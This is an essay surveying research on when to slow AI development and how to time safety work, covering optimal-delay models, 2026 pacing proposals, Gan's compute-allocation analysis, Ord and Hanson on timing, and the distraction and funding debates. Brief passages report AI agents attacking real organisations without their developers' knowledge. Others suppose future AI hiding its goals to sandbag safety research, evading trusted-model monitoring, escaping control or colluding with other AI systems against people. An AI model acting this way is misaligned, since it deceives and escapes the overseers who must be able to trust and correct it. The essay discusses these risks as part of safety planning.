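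That sum is based on the assumption that the money would remove the whole risk, but nobody knows how much the spending would reduce it. Jones allows for this uncertainty and still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during COVID-19 to counter a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

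### When moving faster is safer

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing down can also increase the danger. They assume the world is already dangerous, so stopping growth would not make it safe. As people get richer, they become willing to spend more on staying alive, as in Jones's model, and eventually spend enough to reduce the danger. Faster growth gets them through the dangerous period sooner.

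If the dangerous period carries a 1% risk of extinction each year and lasts fifty years, the total risk is about 40%. If doubling the speed of growth shortens the period to twenty-five years, the total falls to about 22%. The yearly risk could rise somewhat during the shorter period without pushing the total above 40%.

The argument for hurrying works for state risks but not for step risks, which people face at either speed. Developing a technology quickly can also add risk, because people have less time to test each advance. The argument also fails if people could stop at a safe level of technology and avoid the dangerous period.

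Whether faster growth helps also depends on why the dangerous period ends. Growth helps if the period ends because people can afford better safeguards, but if ending it requires researchers to solve a hard problem or governments to agree on a treaty, doubling economic growth may not end it any sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also treat technology as a single quantity that can grow faster or slower, so their model is of little use for judging policies that slow one dangerous technology while speeding up defences against it.

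### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it at once, rather than never, increases life expectancy if:

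(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls sharply if people care less about the distant future. By Bostrom's method, it drops from 97% to about 44% if people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it.

People can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

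delay = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *n* is the death rate afterwards. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. The table shows some of his results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
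|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays usually make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

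The table probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years, which means 2.5% of them die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

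Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers can build the dangerous system but before they deploy it widely. He advises moving quickly up to that point and slowly after it. During the pause, safety researchers could test the real system and use it in their work. In one of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best pause in that example lasts about nine months.

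A late pause helps only if developers have tests ready, will act on the results, and can study the system safely. Holding back deployment does not always prevent harm, since the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation.

### Who counts, and who decides?

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without taking responsibility for it. He also objects that the model counts how long and how well people live but ignores most of what they want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

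A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think the interests of existing people are all that matters, but that they may be one part of a more plausible moral view. Another commenter defended the focus on existing people, noting that people have fewer children than ever and mostly argue about politics that affects the living. That is some evidence about how people behave, but it does not show that they would be indifferent to extinction.

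The weight given to future people can greatly change how much delay is justified. If only humanity's survival counts, individual deaths are no longer a reason against waiting, but the chance that something else destroys humanity first still is. People should then keep waiting as long as another year lowers the risk of extinction from AI by more than it raises the risk from other causes.

Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of about 0.07% a year from everything except AI. At that rate, if the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it is worth waiting about 32 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. With the same figures, Bostrom's table gives a delay of eight months, after which the risk is still almost 19%. The longer delay assumes that safety research keeps succeeding for three decades and that nobody launches the AI in the meantime.

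### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, several people inside and outside the AI industry proposed slowing down the most advanced AI. AI company employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. On 5 August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to Pace the US Frontier*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes its four options:

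- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.
- Companies do AI research only with models that are some months out of date, such as nine months.
- Independent assessors estimate the existential risk each company creates, which may not exceed a limit such as 1% a month.

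In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two to test AI systems, understand how they work and make them pursue the right goals. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

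Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and CBS News quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think slowing down is not enough and want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence.

Bostrom gives more specific reasons for caution about pausing AI development. People who pause too early may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Development may move to secret military programmes or to countries that take fewer precautions. A temporary ban might become permanent, and the organisation that enforces it might become dangerously powerful. AI might also advance suddenly when the pause ends, although Heninger found no such effect in other technologies.

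Most of Bostrom's objections are to particular ways of pausing. A company can also use part of its lead over competitors to pause and test a system. This requires no new government agency, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. It avoids several of the problems Bostrom raises, but it is short when competitors are close behind.

### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out whether a government could guarantee both that the danger from AI never rises above a monthly ceiling and that no level of capability arrives more than twelve months late. Twelve months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

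Gan's example covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe would occur.

1. Without any safety research, running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, at which a catastrophe would take about eleven days on average. The ceiling is 0.049 a month, so researchers have to make the model about 57 times safer.
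2. Making it 57 times safer means halving the danger about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power of 5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them together take about 17 months.
4. Development may last at most 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay. So 17 months of safety research fits.

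If safety research is only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it takes the full 30 months and leaves no time to develop the AI. If it is any less productive, no set of rules would let the government keep both promises.

A company also needs computing power to build the models, so Gan looks for a plan that leaves enough for both development and safety research. In his plan, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, the schedule takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

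This plan fulfils both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. At the assumed productivity, the plan's chance of catastrophe is 2%. The plan is a large loss for customers, who get no service for 30 months and, over five years, lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, it could choose a plan that begins with only seven and a half months of pure safety research. Customers would then lose about 4% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%.

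### Judgements behind the numbers

The inputs to Gan's example are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% risk and the 18-month schedule. It also judged that strict regulation would lower the risk to about 40%, and Gan worked backwards from this to estimate how productive safety research is. He concluded that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, but nobody has measured anything like this effect in a real AI company.

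Other people think the risk is much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10% for extremely bad outcomes. In his model, safety research has to be just as productive when the risk is lower, provided the ceiling is lowered in proportion, but the delay can prevent less harm. If the original risk is 5%, even a perfect plan can remove only five percentage points, while customers lose just as much.

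The ceiling also allows a high total risk, since a hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The total risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk over the whole period would be a clearer promise than a monthly limit.

If safety research does not work at all, slowing down can make catastrophe more likely. Gan tests a rule like the AI Futures Project's second option, with 25% of computing power for safety and about 8% for improving capabilities. When the safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models (the "state risk" that Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise).

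Gan's example also conflicts with Bostrom's advice to pause late. In the basic version, a one-year pause at the very beginning lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and starting later never lowers it further. The first model is not very dangerous, so waiting with it adds little risk, and everything researchers learn protects people from the stronger models that follow. In the last month of development, the model is so dangerous that pausing with it adds more risk than the research removes.

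The best time to start a pause in Gan's example moves to about nine months in if stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of what researchers learn at the beginning is useless by the end. Bostrom's advice rests mainly on the first assumption. Bostrom and Gan also disagree less than they seem to, because Gan's example begins only once AI has automated software engineering. Pausing at the start of it therefore does not mean pausing today.

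Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research without changing the development schedule. If customers give up about two months' worth of their normal services over those 18 months, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. These figures depend on the same kind of judgements, but they suggest that part of the benefit people expect from a slowdown comes from extra safety research, which companies could do without slowing down.

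### What a rival changes

How long a country can delay depends on how far ahead it is. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. The table shows how productive safety research must be, at a minimum, to keep the delay within different limits, using Gan's figure of 17.2 months of necessary research.

| Delay allowed | Total time for development | Minimum productivity, compared with Gan's assumption |
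|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 96% |
| 6 months | 24 months | 72% |
| 12 months | 30 months | 57% |
| 24 months | 42 months | 41% |

A country with a short lead therefore has to be much more confident in its safety research. These figures are also a best case, because they leave out the computing power needed to build the AI.

Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but a real rival may respond to a delay. It might speed up because it sees a chance to take the lead, or slow down because it has less to fear. In the racing models, a team with a narrow lead takes fewer precautions, so each side's choice affects how safe the other's AI will be.

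Suppose a careful developer would create a 20% risk by launching now and a 10% risk by launching in a year, while a careless rival would create a 30% risk. If the rival has a 25% chance of launching first during that year, the expected risk from waiting is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, so waiting is still safer. If the chance is 50%, waiting and launching now are equally dangerous, and above 50%, waiting unilaterally is more dangerous.

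If both sides waited and took the same care, the risk would be 10% whoever launched first. Bostrom thinks the United States and China might manage a limited version of this if they were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive. They could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle.

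## Which safety work should be done now and which later?

A delay is only as useful as the safety work people do during it, and different kinds of work become useful at different times. Training young researchers today may bring benefits in ten years, but fixing a weakness in a particular AI model has to wait until the model exists.

### Ord's five effects

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives one main reason to work later, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to tackle it. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger was more urgent, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have achieved more. If she had waited, she could have used that knowledge to choose what to work on.

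Four other effects favour working early.

| Effect | What people gain by starting early | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Course setting | They redirect an effort before it has gone far the wrong way | Noticing that a movement is training the wrong specialists |
| Self-improvement | They have longer to use a lasting ability | Getting a degree or political influence |
| Growth | They turn work now into more work later | Investing money or recruiting people |
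| Serial depth | They have time for steps that must happen in order | Building a skyscraper one floor at a time |

Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He thought growing the movement could be very powerful, and that an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one hour becomes about 95 after twenty-five years, but only about six if the growth stops after ten.

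He guessed, without data, that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and that work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. If both figures are relative to an hour of well-timed research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 would have been worth more than a hundred hours of premature research.

Ord also made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, or that makes the subject respectable enough to attract other scientists. A commenter added that a group attracts researchers by doing interesting research, and will draw people who like to talk if it only talks about research.

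### How has the advice held up?

Ord recommended growth, self-improvement and course setting for the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. In January 2026, Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers whether the effective altruism movement had divided its resources well. One reader argued for more investment in growth, because the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. Another recommended recruiting like the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to take up meaningful careers. A third said that people who expect AI very soon had too much influence on the discussion. These three replies are weak evidence, especially since members of a movement may overvalue its growth.

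The history of AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI, better supports the advice to invest in growth. In *Broad Timelines*, also published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord (2026) recalls that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field ten years earlier. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. However, Ord chose a successful example, and fields that never took off are easy to forget.

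Nearsightedness was a real problem too. In 2014 nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so researchers who worked on controlling one particular kind of AI could easily have picked the wrong kind. But people who wait for a danger to become clear may wait too long, as anyone relying on the biosecurity panel's dates would have done.

Ord's forecast has barely changed. In 2014 he relied on a survey that gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, and his median date for transformative AI is now 2038. But twelve years have passed, so by his own reasoning, specific research should get a larger share of the work today than it did then.

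### When nobody knows the deadline

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive also favours doing some specific research now. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that only the people working now can help make AI safe if it arrives early, whereas many people will have had time to work on this if it arrives late.

Extra safety work usually achieves less as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success. One more year of work then raises that chance about ten times as much when the total is ten years as when it is a hundred. If those are the totals for early and late arrival, preparing for early arrival is about twice as valuable, even if it is only a fifth as likely.

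His first model multiplies three ratios:

value of work for early arrival ÷ value of work for late arrival = (chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (usefulness of today's work if early ÷ its usefulness if late) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

"Early" meant within twenty years, or by 2035, and "late" meant the fifty years after that. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early arrival was about three times as valuable as work for late arrival, even though early arrival was much less likely.

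His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on, what matters is how much work people have already done for each case. The median answer was three times as much for late arrival, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this measure, work for late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work for early arrival.

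The individual estimates varied so much that the first model's result ranges from 0.12, using the lowest ones, to 153, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that both kinds of work were worth doing, and that people were perhaps doing too little to prepare for early arrival. Forecasts have since moved closer to his early period, which strengthens the case for that preparation, but many more people have joined the field, which weakens it.

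In a discussion of *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a commenter asked whether the argument assumed that AI would advance suddenly. If there are clear signposts first, people could wait to start the work until they see one. This holds only if the signpost leaves at least as much time as the work takes.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that most of this effort is premature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says that people will know more about the problem later, and will have more resources if they save them now. He compares working on it now to people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war. He thinks a field is worth building only shortly before people need it, and he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

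Hanson makes an exception for a sudden, local intelligence explosion, often called "foom". *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) describes how a small team's AI could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours or months. Nobody could correct a mistake after that, so the safety work would have to come first.

A leap would also be hard to predict. If it is equally likely in any year and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of it happening next year is 0.5%, which Hanson considers high enough to justify some action. If progress instead takes many small steps and most of them remain, the chance for next year is far lower. Hanson expects small steps because most innovation has happened that way.

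If AI advances without a leap, Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, would rely on the laws, competition and social norms that already restrain companies and armies. For example, if a taxi company's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it. If an AI driving a car injured bystanders, liability insurance could compensate them, but insurance can't compensate anyone for extinction.

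*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* agrees that the speed of self-improvement is a crux. But in *Linkpost*, an online discussion of Hanson's 2022 essay, one commenter argues that AI could also take over gradually. As AI systems come to run more of the economy, they might gain more by cooperating with one another than with people, much as European colonisers conquered other peoples even while fighting among themselves. A sceptic replies that people build AI systems and put each one to work for somebody, so there is no reason to expect them to unite against us. Another participant objects that even if AI is only decades away, people would do better to invest the money unless they can do something useful about it now.

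This last objection is the most practical one, but it has weakened. Hanson told AI Impacts that people usually anticipate problems well only when they have concrete designs to study. Researchers now have such designs, including agents that attacked a real company without their developer's knowledge. By Hanson's test, much more AI safety work is therefore worth doing now than in 2019. Even if progress is gradual, work still needs to start early, because a treaty can take longer to agree than the warning lasts.

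### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord asks what people should do when transformative AI might arrive very soon or very late. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives in 3 to 100 years, or roughly between 2029 and 2126.

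Ord warns officials against using uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date they like for the arrival of transformative AI. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not plan as if it won't erupt, even though that is more likely. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away, because he expects it to last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

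He recommends hedging towards early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments do too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much.

If AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead the industry, and China may make its own advanced chips. Plans that depend on who is in charge today would be of little use. People who predicted disaster by 2027 might also have lost credibility. Hanson similarly worries that early warnings will lead the public to ignore later ones.

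If the technology arrives late, there is also time for slow investments such as founding an organisation, training students or doing basic research. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. This chance reduces the book's expected value by about 20%, so a book that would otherwise do three times as much good as a quick project would still do 2.4 times as much on average.

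However, he notes that fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, which makes quick, direct work more valuable. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time.

The choice also depends on whether a person can offer expertise or money. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a research note, tentatively advises experts who can start at once to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, and funders to aim at arrival around 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in a year or two, because new organisations need time to grow and researchers to train.

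By two estimates in the note, a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover would be about 30% or 50% more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a rushed arrival makes it easier for a small group to seize power. On those estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The inputs are personal guesses, and the note describes some of them as "illegible".

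### Leaving safety research to future AI

A newer reason to wait is that AI may soon do safety research more cheaply than people can. A commenter on Hanson's 2017 post already suggested using friendlier AI systems to help control the others. According to the research note, once AI can do a particular job, a funder can "employ" as many equally skilled AI workers as the computing budget allows, without finding and training them.

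Suppose ten researchers could start now and do 50 researcher-years of work over five years. If they wait until AI makes each of them twenty times as productive, they will do the equivalent of 200 researcher-years in one year. It would be better to save the money and wait.

But that calculation depends on how long the period of useful help lasts. If AI becomes dangerous three months after it becomes that helpful, the researchers will do only 50 researcher-years of work, no more than they could have done without its help. According to the research note, the period is likely to be longer if AI arrives later, because progress would then probably be slower.

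AI may also help with some tasks more than others. If half of the work still takes people as long as before, speeding up the other half twentyfold makes the whole only 1.9 times as fast. The ten researchers would then do 19 researcher-years of work in their final year instead of 200. Today's models are weakest at tasks where success is hard to check. Much safety research is like this, because nobody can easily tell whether a method will still work on a more capable system.

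Future AI might also do poor safety research on purpose. A model that hides its goals could make the research look good, and people would struggle to notice mistakes in work beyond their own ability. One common plan is to use weaker, trusted models to watch the stronger ones. According to the research note, this would probably work less well if capabilities rise quickly, because the gap between the two would be larger.

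The prospect of AI help is a good reason to postpone routine research whose results people can check, but not the work that would make that help trustworthy, such as finding ways to catch a model that deliberately does bad research. Even with thousands of AI workers, governments would still need time to negotiate a treaty or to recruit and train inspectors.

### An example portfolio

The short overview *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends spreading work over several time-frames, because different dangers peak at different times and may take different forms depending on when they arrive. The table divides an imaginary budget for one AI risk (agents escaping their developers' control) and one biological risk (mirror bacteria).

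| When the work pays off | Agents escaping control | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | 50%: secure the systems that run agents, test monitoring on current models, and learn to check safety research done by AI | 25%: agree where research should stop, and study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules |
| In five years or more | 30%: train researchers and inspectors, negotiate international rules, and do basic research on detecting hidden goals | 50%: write laws and treaties, and train specialists in both synthetic biology and immunology |
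| Only once more is known | 20%: save money for routine research by future AI and for safeguards specific to new designs | 25%: save money for producing treatments and for protecting crops |

The percentages are illustrations. Half of the AI budget goes to immediate work because AI agents have already broken into real organisations, and researchers can study those agents. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 should move money from the second row to the first. If they instead agree with Hanson that it is a century away, they should move money to the third row, though probably not all of it, because today's agents can already do harm.

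Most estimates put mirror bacteria at least ten years away, so the second row gets the largest share. Agreeing where research should stop belongs in the first row because it costs little and will be harder once laboratories have invested in mirror ribosomes. Mass production of mirror antibiotics can wait, since the drugs might expire before anyone needed them, but work to estimate how long the factories would take to build should start now. If they would take ten years and mirror bacteria could appear with little warning, some of the money in the third row belongs in the second.

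## Does acting on future risks take away from present needs?

Money and research time spent on future dangers could go to other problems. People die of malaria every day, and AI already spreads false information and reproduces social biases. Critics who say that future risks distract from problems like these may mean that work on future risks takes attention away, that it takes money away, or that people alive today have a stronger moral claim to help. One of these claims can be true even if the others are false.

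### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that responds to the editorial, notes that the *Washington Post* ran a similar piece a week later. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the complaint as the Distraction Argument:

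1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that fear of extinction from AI has driven investment, given technology executives more power, or drawn attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than such fear does. Technology executives were already powerful, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and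 historically inaccurate pictures, so companies still worry about present failures. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

They also reject the second premise, because people can pay attention to both kinds of harm, and rules for today's AI may make future AI safer. But they concede some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias might put most of their effort into cleaning the training data, which may do little to stop a future system from seizing power.

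Companies and politicians kept working on present harms in these examples, but the examples don't show how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of various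 outcomes.

The table compares people who read about existential risk with those who read nothing.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

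The asterisks mark results that could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. They registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to succeed even if the headlines had no effect.

The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the threshold after the adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of that experiment, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

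There is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public care less about present harms. The evidence is much weaker for years of news coverage, and it can't show what happens to laws or budgets. People can rate both dangers 9 out of 10 in a survey, but when a parliament works on one bill, it has less time for others.

Warnings about extinction may not hold public attention well enough to crowd out many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not kept the public engaged, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about lost jobs or harm to mental health. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in it.

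### Does the money come from present needs?

Private donors gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026, according to figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money may be counted twice.

International aid for health is far larger than private giving to AI safety, but it fell by more than a fifth in 2025, to $39.1 billion, according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). Think Global Health (2025) attributes most of the fall to the United States, which cut its contribution by more than $9 billion. That cut was about sixteen times what private donors gave to AI safety that year, and there is no sign the government made it to pay for AI safety. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) forecasts that total aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026, with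 the deepest cuts in health.

AI safety therefore explains almost none of the decline in health aid, but individual donors still have to choose between the two. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of AI safety. It gave the field about $400 million in 2025, money it could have spent on present needs instead. It also approved over $400 million to help people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

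Suppose a good health charity can save a life for $5,000. The $550 million that donors gave to AI safety could then have saved 110,000 lives. Nobody knows how much of that money would otherwise have gone to such charities, but if only a fifth had, that share would have saved 22,000 lives.

Giving to both AI safety and global health is growing. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50% in 2025. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, expects its grants to rise from $418 million in 2025 to around $1 billion in 2026, with support from Coefficient Giving (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). This growth makes it less likely that AI safety is leaving global health short of donations, although global health might have received even more without AI safety giving.

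Some AI safety funding would probably never have gone to health charities. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on an online forum, governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety companies. Those investors expect a profit, which they wouldn't get from donating to a health charity.

### The ordinary case for prevention

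Governments can justify spending on catastrophic risks without valuing distant generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take the cost-benefit analysis that American officials use for road safety and apply it to a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters.

1. The programme costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
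2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. If Americans faced the same risk as everyone else, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $7 million or more, so those lives are worth at least $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

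About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

The calculation relies on Ord's high estimates of risk, which imply about a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe per decade. If the true chance is a tenth of that and the programme still removes the same share of the risk, the benefit falls to about $65 billion and the programme fails the test.

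The case for the pandemic measures is stronger, and they make up more than nine-tenths of the costs that Shulman and Thornley list. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. If such pandemics happen about once a century, that reduction would mean preventing only one in five. The AI measures would cost about $10 billion over the decade.

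A programme can pass this test without being the cheapest way to save lives. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. Reducing it by 0.5 percentage points would lower the cost to $16,000 each. Both are good value compared with what governments pay for road safety, but a charity that saves a life for $5,000 is much better value. Someone who wants only to save as many people as possible today might therefore prefer the charity, unless some parts of the programme are unusually cheap.

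### The claims of future people

Longtermists usually give future people much more weight in this comparison. Longtermism is roughly the view that the best thing we can do today is benefit people in the far future. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that recent arguments for it rely on how enormous that future could be. If 100 trillion people might live after us, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would allow 100 million more lives on average.

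Many people deny that it is a loss if somebody never comes into existence. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument would require too much of people today. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose huge burdens on people now for tiny reductions in the risk. They might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay scientists large salaries to stop working on anything slightly dangerous. Voters would not accept this, so a democratic government could not do it for long.

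Thorstad's point about background risk, the other dangers humanity would still face, is a different objection and applies even if future lives count as much as present ones. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that the risk of extinction per century, *r*, never changes.

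The value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries.

- Their chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*.
- If they survive, they gain this century's value plus the value of everything after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* = *v* ÷ *r*.
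- The value of their action is therefore *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*.

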